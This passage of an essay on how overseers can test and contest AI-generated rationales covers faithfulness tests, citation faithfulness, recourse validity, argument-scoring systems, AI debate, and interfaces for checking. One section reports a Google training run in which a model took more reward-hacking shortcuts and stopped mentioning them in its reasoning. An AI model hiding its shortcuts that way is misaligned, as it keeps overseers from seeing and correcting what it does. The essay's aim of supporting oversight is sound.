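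The 57.6% figure overstates how poor the rationales were. It compares the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and with only three runs per factor, one of the 15 will often come out ahead by chance. The first factor the models named was usually important, since altering it changed the choice of adviser in 73% of runs on average. A stated reason is therefore a good place to start testing, but the three named factors are a poor guide to what else mattered.

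The errors also followed a pattern. When a prompt contained an attempted jailbreak (an attempt to talk a chatbot out of its rules), the models were more likely to cite it than any other kind of risk. Yet harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. A safety reviewer who tallied the stated reasons would misjudge which risks most affected the scores.

More reasoning reduced omissions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave explanations in 76% of adviser cases that left out a factor more sufficient than one it named. With the most reasoning, this fell to 40%. In the prompt task, the rate fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

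Pawar and colleagues made the models choose their reasons from a fixed list. When models could use their own words in the adviser task, asking the same question again changed about 93% of the reasons, compared with 24% when they chose from the list. Much of the change was paraphrase, but anyone who wants to test a reason has to know which fact it refers to.

### Citations attached to a finished claim

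A citation is also a small explanation, because it implies that the model took the claim from the cited passage. The model may instead have generated the claim from its training and then found a passage with matching words. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalisation*, and defines a citation as faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and influenced it.

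Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations, on real search questions, which it answered using five passages from Wikipedia. They took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it without any context to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase in its answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

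Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test doesn't support a claim that broad. They measured how often the model cites a passage containing a planted phrase, not how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant passage with the answer added at the end arguably does support the answer. The random passages are better evidence, and the rate for those was much lower. The study also covered only one model, which is now old.

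An unfaithful citation does limited harm to an overseer. If the care-home note cites complaint 9 as evidence of a double dose, the inspector can read complaint 9 and see whether it supports the claim, even if the model never used it. But she can't assume that the claim would disappear if the relatives withdrew complaint 9, because the model might repeat the claim and cite complaint 11 instead.

Whether citations are correct is a separate matter. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Bin Moin and colleagues, 2026) still quotes these figures, but they describe products from two years ago and are no guide to current ones. Faria's team tested their own research system on 500 questions in Bangla about Bangladesh's labour law. Its rate of wrongly accepting claims was 8.1%, within the 10% limit the team had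 set. The earlier audit measured something different, so the two results do not establish a trend.

The system's handling of citations is more informative. The parts that argue a case can cite only passages the system has already retrieved, and software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the statute. A check like this would have caught *R v J*, the non-existent case in the Crown Prosecution Service's record. The check can't show that a genuine quotation supports the claim next to it, so an overseer still has to read the passage.

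### True reasons that lead nowhere

A family applies for public housing in the United States. It has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in, and under the federal rules either fact alone makes it ineligible. When asked to explain the refusal, Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly cited the asset limit and the regulation behind it but didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

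*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses this case to introduce *recourse validity*. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval while the person's request stays the same. Let *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ be the independent reasons for a refusal, each a set of facts sufficient to cause it, and let *C* be the set of cited facts that the person may change. The explanation has recourse validity exactly when *C* shares at least one fact with every *R*ᵢ. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets lacks recourse validity because it shares no fact with the second reason.

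The experiment used seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because the rules ran as code, the exact reasons for each refusal were known in advance. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. In six of the seven sets, for at least 95% of the possible refusals with two or more independent reasons, no single correct reason gave recourse.

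For refusals involving several broken rules, the leading commercial models gave recourse in 92–99% of cases and small open models in 23–70%. The leading models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. The leading models did much better than the paper's title suggests, but a public body that runs a small model on its own computers to protect personal data would get the small models' lower rates.

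When AI judges rated whether an explanation's stated reasons were true, their ratings were little better than guessing at separating explanations that gave recourse from those that did not. The judges gave 84–89% of explanations four or five points out of five, depending on the model. When the question was whether acting on the explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated the two groups almost perfectly, though another did so only moderately well. A human reviewer who only confirms that the cited rule applies is making the first, weaker check.

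Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the success rate of the 14 weaker open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving the model a complete list of the reasons worked even better, and three small models then gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. In a system with fixed rules, an agency should therefore compute the reasons from the rules and use the model only to put them into words.

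Another result supports Pasquale and Malgieri. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, gave recourse in 97% of cases when it had the rules, but in 58% when it had to explain a refusal without seeing them. The second condition is close to their scenario of a model that explains another system's decision. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%.

A person who seeks recourse accepts the decision and changes the facts, while a challenger argues that the decision was wrong, but the same logic applies to both. If the family proves that the agency overvalued its assets, the refusal still stands because of the home. To overturn it, the family has to disprove at least one fact behind each independent reason. An explanation that omits a reason can therefore lead someone to spend months proving an error that doesn't change the outcome.

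Some applicants can respond to a refusal only by challenging it. In the three benefit systems, 45–86% of the possible refusals with several reasons depended on things an applicant cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. These percentages count combinations of facts, not real applicants. Advice on what to change does not help people refused for such reasons, but they can still challenge the refusal if, for example, the agency recorded their citizenship wrongly.

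The method depends on exact rules. No code can compute whether 14 complaints amount to "systemic failure", so the care regulator can't give its model a complete list of reasons. The regulator can ask the model for every ground and test each one by rerunning the analysis, but it will not know whether the list is complete.

### Faithful fragments that lawyers reject

Caputo hopes that overseers will eventually be able to examine what happens inside a model. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried something similar on a smaller scale. They trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They then used two techniques to extract the text fragments on which each prediction seemed to depend. The fragments came from the case documents, so the experiment did not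 test reasons written by a model.

The better technique did well on the tests of faithfulness. Removing its fragments lowered the model's confidence far more than removing random ones, with scores of 0.78 and 0.45. A legal expert then read only the fragments from ten cases. In seven, the fragments neither supported a finding of a violation nor were sufficient to reach one. The same was true in nine of the ten with the other technique. Many fragments were scraps such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". The whole passages that a second expert selected from the same cases were far more sufficient, even though they were shorter in total.

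This is only an indication, since it rests on one expert's judgement of ten cases. The expert who selected the passages also knew that the Court had found a violation, and so worked backwards from the result, as Pasquale and Malgieri accuse language models of doing. The passages were still the more useful explanation. Lawyers can evidently find grounds for an argument in text that played no part in producing the result, if it contains the right facts.

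The fragments could help an overseer decide whether a court should use such a tool, although nobody could base an appeal on "the neighbours". She would want to know that the tool's predictions depend on dates and paragraph numbers. But she would first have to trust the extraction, and the measures of faithfulness that Namazov's team used gave conflicting results about which technique was better. Evidence from inside a model may therefore be open to dispute too.

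### Training models to write acceptable reasons

An accident at Google suggests how one remedy, training models to give better reasons, can go wrong. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of misconduct such as *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good grade without properly doing the task. In a small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

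Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

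In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty had made it mention them less. This was one small run that did not feed into any product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a person reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. But anyone who judged progress by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

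The rationale an official reads is usually part of the model's final answer, which developers routinely train to match what people rate highly. If raters prefer rationales that cite proper considerations, a model can improve its ratings by citing them, whether or not they affect its decisions. Suppose the government had trained a model never to mention race or religion in its rationales for cancelling humanities grants. The model might have selected the same grants, and the plaintiffs would have lost some of their most direct evidence of discrimination. Caputo describes officials who have adapted to the same kind of incentive by learning to write documents that survive review.

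Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding rationales for qualities that someone can check, such as whether the cited passage supports the claim, rather than for sounding appropriate. They also need to test whether the stated reasons affect the output, using cases that were not in the training data. A public body that buys such a model should ask for the test results, because rationales that read better than last year's may only reflect better training in what readers like.

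### What an unfaithful rationale can still do

A rationale's claims about the world are true or false regardless of how the model reached its conclusion. If the care-home note says that a nurse gave a double dose, an overseer can check the complaint and may find that the claim is false. McDonald found flaws in the grant rationales without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. Even a rationale that a model wrote entirely after reaching its conclusion can reveal a misread source or a gap in the argument.

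The company cannot tell from the explanation whether correcting the mistake would change the recommendation. The regulator can find out by correcting the file and running the analysis again, but the model may then make the same recommendation for a new reason, and this could happen again if the company refutes that reason too.

The *Chenery* rule stops this by holding an authority to the grounds it gave when it acted. If the inspector adopts the rationale as her own and its main ground fails, she has to decide again, even if the model could supply another ground in seconds. The rationale then commits the inspector, and it matters much less to the company whether it faithfully reflects the model's calculations. This also answers part of Pasquale and Malgieri's objection, provided she has considered the evidence and holds those reasons herself. If she signed without reading, the commitment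 still helps the company in court, but nobody has considered the company's case.

Faithfulness matters more to an overseer who is responsible for the tool itself. If newspaper articles drive the recommendations, the articles will affect every company with bad press, and every statement about double doses in the rationales could still be true. A safety reviewer at an AI company has the same problem with a monitor that cites jailbreaks when something else drives its output. She should first alter the factors the model cites, then some it did not mention.

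## Systems that set out arguments for and against

Testing a model by altering its inputs takes many runs, and the affected person rarely has access to the model. In a different design that some researchers have tried, a language model writes arguments for and against a conclusion and gives each one a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then turns those strengths into a score for the conclusion. An overseer who rejects an argument can change its strength and work out the new score on a pocket calculator.

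### A score from a fixed formula

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes ArgLLMs, a system for judging whether claims are true. The software prompts a model for one argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. It can then prompt for arguments supporting and attacking each of those. The model rates how convincing each argument is. The claim also needs a *base score*, its strength before the arguments are taken into account, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.

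The formula, DF-QuAD, dates from 2016. It combines supporting arguments of strengths *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ into a total support *S*:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ)

It combines the attacking arguments into a total attack *A* in the same way, and a side with no arguments has a total of 0. The claim's base score *b* then moves up or down:

- if *S* is greater than *A*, the score is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*);
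- otherwise, the score is *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*).

If an argument has its own supporting and attacking arguments, the software scores those first. A good attack on an argument that supports the claim therefore lowers that argument's score before it counts towards the claim.

Suppose the conclusion that the company handles medicines unsafely has a base score of 0.5. An inspection report on repeated dosing errors at one home supports it with a strength of 0.8. The pharmacy audit, which blames an outside supplier, attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The resulting score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60. If the care regulator accepts any conclusion that scores above 0.5, it accepts this one.

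The inspector then shows that the company had already sold the home described in the report, so someone else made the errors. She lowers the report's strength to 0.3 rather than removing it, because the company had trained most of the staff. The score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35, and the conclusion no longer holds. If she had removed the report, the score would have been 0.20.

This calculation tests materiality directly. The inspector can also enter several corrections together. This guards against dismissing each error as too small to matter, which is a risk with the many exaggerations in the West Midlands report.

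Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument for a claim cannot lower the claim's score, and strengthening or adding an argument against it cannot raise the score. Someone who disputes a chatbot's answer in conversation has no such guarantee. But the guarantee allows the score to stay the same. If one supporting argument has a strength of 1, *S* equals 1 whatever the strengths of the others, so an overseer could refute all the others without changing the score. Another formula, quadratic energy, has a stricter guarantee that avoids this.

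### Arguments from memory, documents and guidelines

ArgLLMs takes its arguments from what the model learned in training, so an overseer may have no document to check. In one of the paper's examples, the arguments for and against the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works give a historian little to look up. The supporting argument was that the works had been controversial, and the attacking argument began by pointing out the lack of precise historical records.

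*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved passages as the arguments instead. The model only labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then labels which of the relevant passages support or contradict each other. Every passage and the claim start with a strength of 0.5. An overseer can open a passage and object to its label or its strength, which makes ArgRAG a much better fit for the inspector's six documents.

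ArgRAG normally uses a formula called quadratic energy, which subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' to get a balance *E*. It converts the size of *E* into a number between 0 and 1, *h* = *E*²/(1 + *E*²). A positive balance raises the base score *b* by (1 − *b*)*h*, and a negative one lowers it by *bh*. Because passages can support or attack each other in both directions, the software repeats the calculation until the strengths settle. In one example, a hypothetical user thinks the study behind a supporting passage is poor and the study behind a contradicting passage is good. Lowering the supporting passage's base score from 0.5 to 0.1 and raising the contradicting passage's from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the claim's strength to 0.46, which reverses the verdict.

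ArgEval, a system from March 2026, prepares its arguments before any case arrives. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) gave it four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For each of nine treatments, a model wrote arguments for and against, scored them and stated when each one applies. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a general fitness scale. When a patient's description comes in, the model extracts the relevant facts, the software deletes the arguments that do not apply, and DF-QuAD scores the rest.

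The three teams compared their systems with the same language models working without the argument structure. The table gives the model and results for the best version of each system.

| Test | Model | With arguments | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs, claims that play on common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 78% |
| ArgLLMs, claims from medical exams | GPT-4o | 83% | 85% |
| ArgRAG, public health claims | GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 83.8% |
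| ArgRAG, claims by US presidential candidates | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4% | 72.5% |
| ArgEval, treatments for invented patients | Qwen3-30B | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| ArgEval, treatments for invented patients | gpt-oss-20b | 84.9% | 87.8% |

Setting out the arguments therefore did not reduce accuracy much in these tests, and with ArgRAG it improved accuracy. On the health claims, giving GPT-4.1-mini the retrieved passages without sorting them reduced its accuracy to between 64% and 67%, depending on the method. The passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and many were probably irrelevant. Sorting them into supporting, contradicting and irrelevant passages seems to have kept them from misleading the model. However, these models are small or old, and a current one might not need the passages sorted.

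The ArgEval figures are less reliable. The researchers tried eight versions with each model, and the results ranged from 44% to 88%, so picking the best afterwards overstates the system's performance. They also marked generously, accepting any score from 0.5 to 1 for a treatment labelled "recommended", from 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended", and from 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended". A system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would apparently get full marks. The researchers let the ranges overlap because medical decisions are uncertain. They also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, where a constant score would not help, and the best versions of ArgEval did well on that measure too.

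### Correcting one case or every case

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish objections to a result, to the reasoning in one case, and to the model in general. They imagine a bank that refuses loans to people without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. A refused applicant can object to the result by showing that her employer encouraged the break for training. An applicant who can see the reasoning can object that the bank should not have applied the rule to her parental leave. A regulator who reads the rule can object to it without waiting for an applicant to complain, and the bank can then add a general exception.

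ArgLLMs and ArgRAG allow only *case-level challenge*. When the inspector lowers the strength of the report about the sold home, she corrects only that company's score, and the next company that has sold a home will have the same problem. *Rule-level challenge* changes something that the system uses in all cases. ArgEval uses the same arguments and strengths for all patients, so correcting them for one patient also changes the results for others.

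Dejl and colleagues demonstrated this with one invented patient. ArgEval had correctly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy, but it ranked a longer course and surgery above a suitable drug. The arguments against the longer course were correctly based on elderly patients usually doing better with the shorter one, but the arguments in favour outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the strengths of the arguments against and lowered those of the arguments in favour. The arguments about surgery were right, but the model had not identified the patient's tumour, which was in the thalamus, as meeting their conditions, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.

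Corrections made after examining one patient raised the share of correct results across all 360 invented patients from 80% to 88%. With nine treatments per patient, that is about 250 more correct results out of 3,240. This is impressive evidence that a correction prompted by one patient can improve results for others, but weaker evidence that overseers would make the right corrections, because the researchers made them themselves and had the correct answers. They also deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with room to improve.

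The difference between the two repairs would matter to a court. One fixes an identifiable mistake by clarifying that a tumour in the thalamus counts as a reason against surgery. In the other, the researchers adjusted the strengths until the score for the longer course of radiotherapy fell just below 0.5. They chose numbers that produced the answer they already wanted, which is uncomfortably close to after-the-fact justification. A regulator could rescue a weak case against the care company in the same way, by raising the strength of another complaint whenever the company refuted one. Anyone who changes a strength should have to give a reason that does not refer to the result.

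A rule-level correction also affects people who had no part in the dispute. If the care company persuades the regulator to give less weight to complaints from relatives, residents in other homes lose some protection without having had a chance to object. This is a good reason to let affected people challenge their own cases but to let only an overseer, who can first test changes on many cases, alter the common arguments. The overseer should also check earlier decisions. With ArgEval, this takes fairly little computation, because once the facts of a case are on file, only the formula has to run again. If the mistake was in how the model extracted the facts, as with the thalamus, the model also has to reread the old cases.

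None of the three teams tested whether people with a real dispute could use these systems. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, Zhu and colleagues report only benchmark results, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system based on ArgLLMs, which should make such studies easier to run. A useful study would give inspectors a file with a planted error, such as the sold home, and compare how many found it using the arguments and scores with how many found it using an ordinary note.

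### Who supplies the arguments and the numbers

An obvious objection to all three systems is that they still rely on a language model for most of the analysis. In ArgLLMs and ArgEval it writes and scores the arguments, and in ArgRAG it decides which passages support the claim. The teams reply that the final step is open to inspection, since a formula computes the conclusion from the displayed arguments and the display faithfully shows that computation. This is true, and it is more than an ordinary generated rationale offers. But the display doesn't explain why the model gave the inspection report a strength of 0.8. If a critical newspaper article in the file made the model's assessment harsher, that bias would affect the score without being visible in the display.

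The base score is the least explained number in ArgLLMs. In the Kepler example, the supporting argument had a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these figures imply that the model gave the claim a base score of about 0.71, so the arguments added only about 0.04. An overseer who read the arguments would see only a small part of the reason for the verdict.

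The accuracy figures suggest that this is common. With the base score fixed at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical claims fell from 83% to 74%. GPT-4o mini lost between seven and nine percentage points on each of the three sets of claims. The most accurate version of ArgLLMs is therefore also the one that relies more on a base score that no argument supports. ArgRAG and the better versions of ArgEval start from 0.5, so they do not have this problem.

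Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of an argument is subjective. They expected people to disagree so much about individual scores that comparing the model's scores with human ones would not be very informative, so they judged the scores by whether they led to correct verdicts. This method works for claims with known answers. The regulator has no known answer against which to check a finding of "systemic failure", and it would have to defend each argument's score individually.

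Relevant arguments may also be missing. ArgLLMs allows only one supporter and one attacker per argument, which would leave out most of a real file. ArgRAG considers only the passages that its search returns. If the model labels all of them irrelevant, the software prompts the model for a verdict without any arguments for the overseer to dispute. ArgEval can hold any number of arguments. Prompting it with a checklist of critical questions, such as whether a better alternative exists, improved some versions and made others worse.

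The teams answer that a user can add what is missing, and the proofs ensure that the addition will not count the wrong way. This helps the care company, which knows about the pharmacy audit, but does little for an inspector who has never heard of it. A tidy display of arguments on both sides may even lead her to think that somebody has already looked for the other side of the case. She would still need a record of what the search excluded.

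Exact numbers can mislead as well. The example about the sold home gave scores of 0.60 and 0.35 with DF-QuAD. With quadratic energy, the same strengths give 0.52 and 0.46. The verdicts agree, but an inspector who saw 0.35 would probably think the case had collapsed, while one who saw 0.46 might think it was nearly even. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of formula made little difference to accuracy, which is some reason to trust the verdicts but doesn't show how much confidence a score deserves. The cutoff of 0.5 is also a choice. Freedman and colleagues thought it suited true-or-false claims and did not test other cutoffs.

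DF-QuAD also treats every argument as a separate reason, which could do real harm in the care company's case. If each of the 14 complaints supports the finding with a strength of only 0.2, their combined strength is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.96. Removing the two bad links lowers this only to 0.93. The company might then show that 14 is exactly its even share of the complaints about medicines, and the inspector might give that argument a strength of 0.9. With all 14 complaints in place, the score would still be 0.53 and the finding would stand, even though the company had shown that its record is ordinary.

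The neutral base score is part of the problem. A score of 0.5 suits a quiz question that is as likely to be true as false, but a regulator that accuses a company normally has to prove its case. If the base score were 0.2, the inspection report and the audit would give a score of 0.36 even before the inspector corrected anything. The base score therefore sets the burden of proof, which is a legal question that should not be left to a model or a software developer by default.

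For these reasons, the formula is more useful for exploring a dispute than for deciding one. An inspector can use it to see which arguments the conclusion depends on and how much their strengths would have to change to reverse it. A conclusion that no reasonable change would reverse is fairly safe from this kind of challenge. But if changing one strength from 0.8 to 0.65 reverses the conclusion, the inspector should read the document behind that argument herself.

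### AI critics and debate

Leofante and colleagues allow for another AI system, not just a person, to do the contesting. Safety researchers had been exploring this for some years because they expected models to produce work that people could not check unaided. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. In a simpler arrangement, one model does the work and a second, the critic, looks for faults in it.

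Early experiments had encouraging but limited results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers about a story they had not read. Two models that had the story argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In the same year, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer false bugs than the critic did alone.

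Both experiments used questions with known answers. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues came closer to real disputes by testing people on contested claims about COVID-19. Some of these people were sceptical of mainstream views. Judges were more accurate after seeing two models argue opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser. The researchers still needed claims with an accepted answer to mark the judges, and many conclusions that officials reach do not have one.

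The inspector could give a critic the finished note and all 220 documents and ask it to find omitted evidence that points the other way, which the argument systems can't do. It would have a good chance of finding the pharmacy audit in seventh place. If it cited the audit, she could read the audit and decide for herself, so the critic's general reliability would hardly matter. An objection without a source, such as "the evidence may not be representative", would only give her more generated text to assess.

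False objections can still lead an inspector to miss sound ones. If the critic raises 30 points and only two are sound, she may stop reading before she reaches them, and if she has dismissed 20 in a row, she is likely to dismiss the next one too quickly. A critic based on the same model that wrote the note may also miss the same errors. The regulator should therefore test the critic on notes with known errors and omissions, counting both the real faults it finds and the false ones it raises, before taking a lack of objections as a sign that a note is sound.

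### Judging proposals for safety research

Some conclusions are hard to check because nobody will know for years whether they were right. For instance, an AI company that wants models to carry out safety research must decide which projects to pursue. If a model could judge this well, it could act as a critic or even the judge in a debate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two proposals is better.

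The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from the other pair of researchers, who had not joined the same discussion. This avoids the weakness in the tests of Consult, where both reviewers started from the same machine-made draft.

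On this measure, people agreed with the benchmark about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score had a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from chance. Almost all the other models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A high score on those tests is therefore a poor guide to this kind of judgement.

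The errors do not look entirely random. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If it scored 60% overall, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question. An overseer who knew about this bias could discount a model's preference in such cases, although 18 pairs are too few to be sure of the bias.

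A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes per proposal, while the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might well do better with more time. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right, but a safety reviewer could not tell when.

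The human discussions are just as relevant to the design of critics. The researchers' preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time before discussion, and the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time afterwards. Some of that gain came from dropping the less confident preferences rather than from discussion. But in the transcripts, some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, and a colleague's objection is a good way to discover such a mistake. A critic could help an inspector working alone notice a misreading by quoting the misread sentence.

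Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. A separate coding model ran the experiments for each AI researcher, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

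The two tests used different models and measured different skills, but together they suggest that a safety reviewer would do better to ask a second model to propose experiments than to ask for its opinion of an analysis. If the analysis concludes that a monitor reacts mainly to jailbreaks, for example, she can ask for an experiment that could prove this wrong, then run it and judge the result herself.

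## Interfaces, records and audits that make challenge possible

A safety reviewer can test an analysis by experiment only if she can change one part of it and see what happens to the rest. Most generated summaries don't allow this, so a reader who doubts one sentence has to accept or reject the whole text. Designers can fix part of the problem by attaching controls to individual links. Solving the rest of the problem depends on what the organisation records, how it checks the output, and whether anyone has to answer objections.

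### Controls on individual links

In the care-home note, clicking the sentence about a double dose in March should open the complaint at the words that supposedly support it. If those words show that the nurse never gave the second dose, the inspector should be able to mark that link as wrong and leave the other 13 alone. The software then has to find everything that depended on the link. Otherwise the note might have a corrected sentence about March but still list a total of 14 medication errors two paragraphs later.

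Another control should let the inspector remove a source, such as the critical newspaper article, and rerun the analysis. Because a model's answers vary, the software could run it ten times with the article and ten times without, and report how often each version recommended an urgent inspection. (Systems that score arguments with a fixed formula can recalculate at once.)

An inspector who doubts a group of complaints needs to see an alternative grouping. Showing her only the differences would be more useful than showing two lists of 1,000 complaints. For example, if a second embedding model keeps 11 of the group's 14 complaints together and moves three elsewhere, she has only those three to read.

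The company could use a limited version of these controls. It cannot see the complainants' names, but it could attach "we sold this home before the incident" to a numbered complaint and require the inspector to respond. The system should save each correction beside the original analysis instead of overwriting it, because a court may later need to know what information the inspector had when she signed. Rejecting a link should also take no more effort than accepting one, because Beck and colleagues found that people were less willing to object when objecting meant extra work.

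### Making checks cheaper

People often ignore the means they have of checking an AI's answers. In earlier experiments, explanations mostly failed to reduce *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task itself. For example, reading a long explanation of a passage may take as much effort as reading the passage.

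They tested this idea on crowdworkers with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), where tracing a highlighted line is much easier than solving the maze.

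Four further experiments supported this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, and that designers can influence that choice.

The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. A generated rationale may be wrong without containing one. If the care-home note omits the pharmacy audit, for example, the inspector can trace every sentence to its source and find no mistake. The result therefore supports exact citations more strongly than longer rationales.

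Later studies suggest that people often won't make the effort to open even a citation. In one comparison in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people shown an answer with one citation checked it in 24 cases and ignored it in 72. People who checked more also trusted the answers less, but the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Experts skip checks too. Of 30 peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in academic papers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly.

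The amount of text a citation opens also matters. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged the evidence offered for a model's answers. They thought a tool called BLIP, which picks out the text behind an answer, gave the right amount of information 82% of the time. They were less satisfied with passages selected by an ordinary search, and one complained that these looked "more like a search result than provenance". Long extracts were hard to interpret even when they contained nothing superfluous, and one participant wanted the software to highlight which sentence supported which part of the answer. These eight people's ratings don't show what helps readers catch errors, but their preference for short extracts fits the maze results.

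*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for researchers that marks claims in an answer that no source supports, and claims in the sources that the answer leaves out. Marking omissions would help an inspector, who would otherwise have to read everything to find them. However, the interface still depends on a model to match the claims, and it covers only the documents given to the system.

### AI-Voyager

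*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for passage-level checking, a website where the public can question and propose changes to laws and policies on AI. The site holds 3,653 versions of documents from city, state, federal and national governments, divided into 812,537 passages. The software records each passage's edition, page and exact position, so a citation opens the right words in the right version of a bill. When a list continues into a new passage, the software repeats the list's opening line, because a clause about consent means little without the words that impose the duty.

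When someone asks a question, a language model searches the documents up to four times and writes an answer as separate statements, each with citations. A second call to the same model then checks each statement against the passages it cites. If support is missing, this second call can trigger another search, and the system removes statements that remain unsupported.

The researchers tested the search on 360 questions that a model had written. They measured recall, here the share of the relevant passages that appeared among the top fifteen results:

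| Version | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Full system | 83.0% |
| Best ordinary search | 80.5% |
| Full system without checking of statements | 76.5% |
| Full system without repeated searches | 73.7% |

Checking the statements helped because it made the system search again for evidence it had missed. The full system beat an ordinary search by only 2.5 percentage points and needed about eight or nine model calls per question instead of two. On a different test, where the system searched a small fixed collection of contracts and privacy policies, recall was 99.1%. This suggests that finding the right documents among thousands is the harder part.

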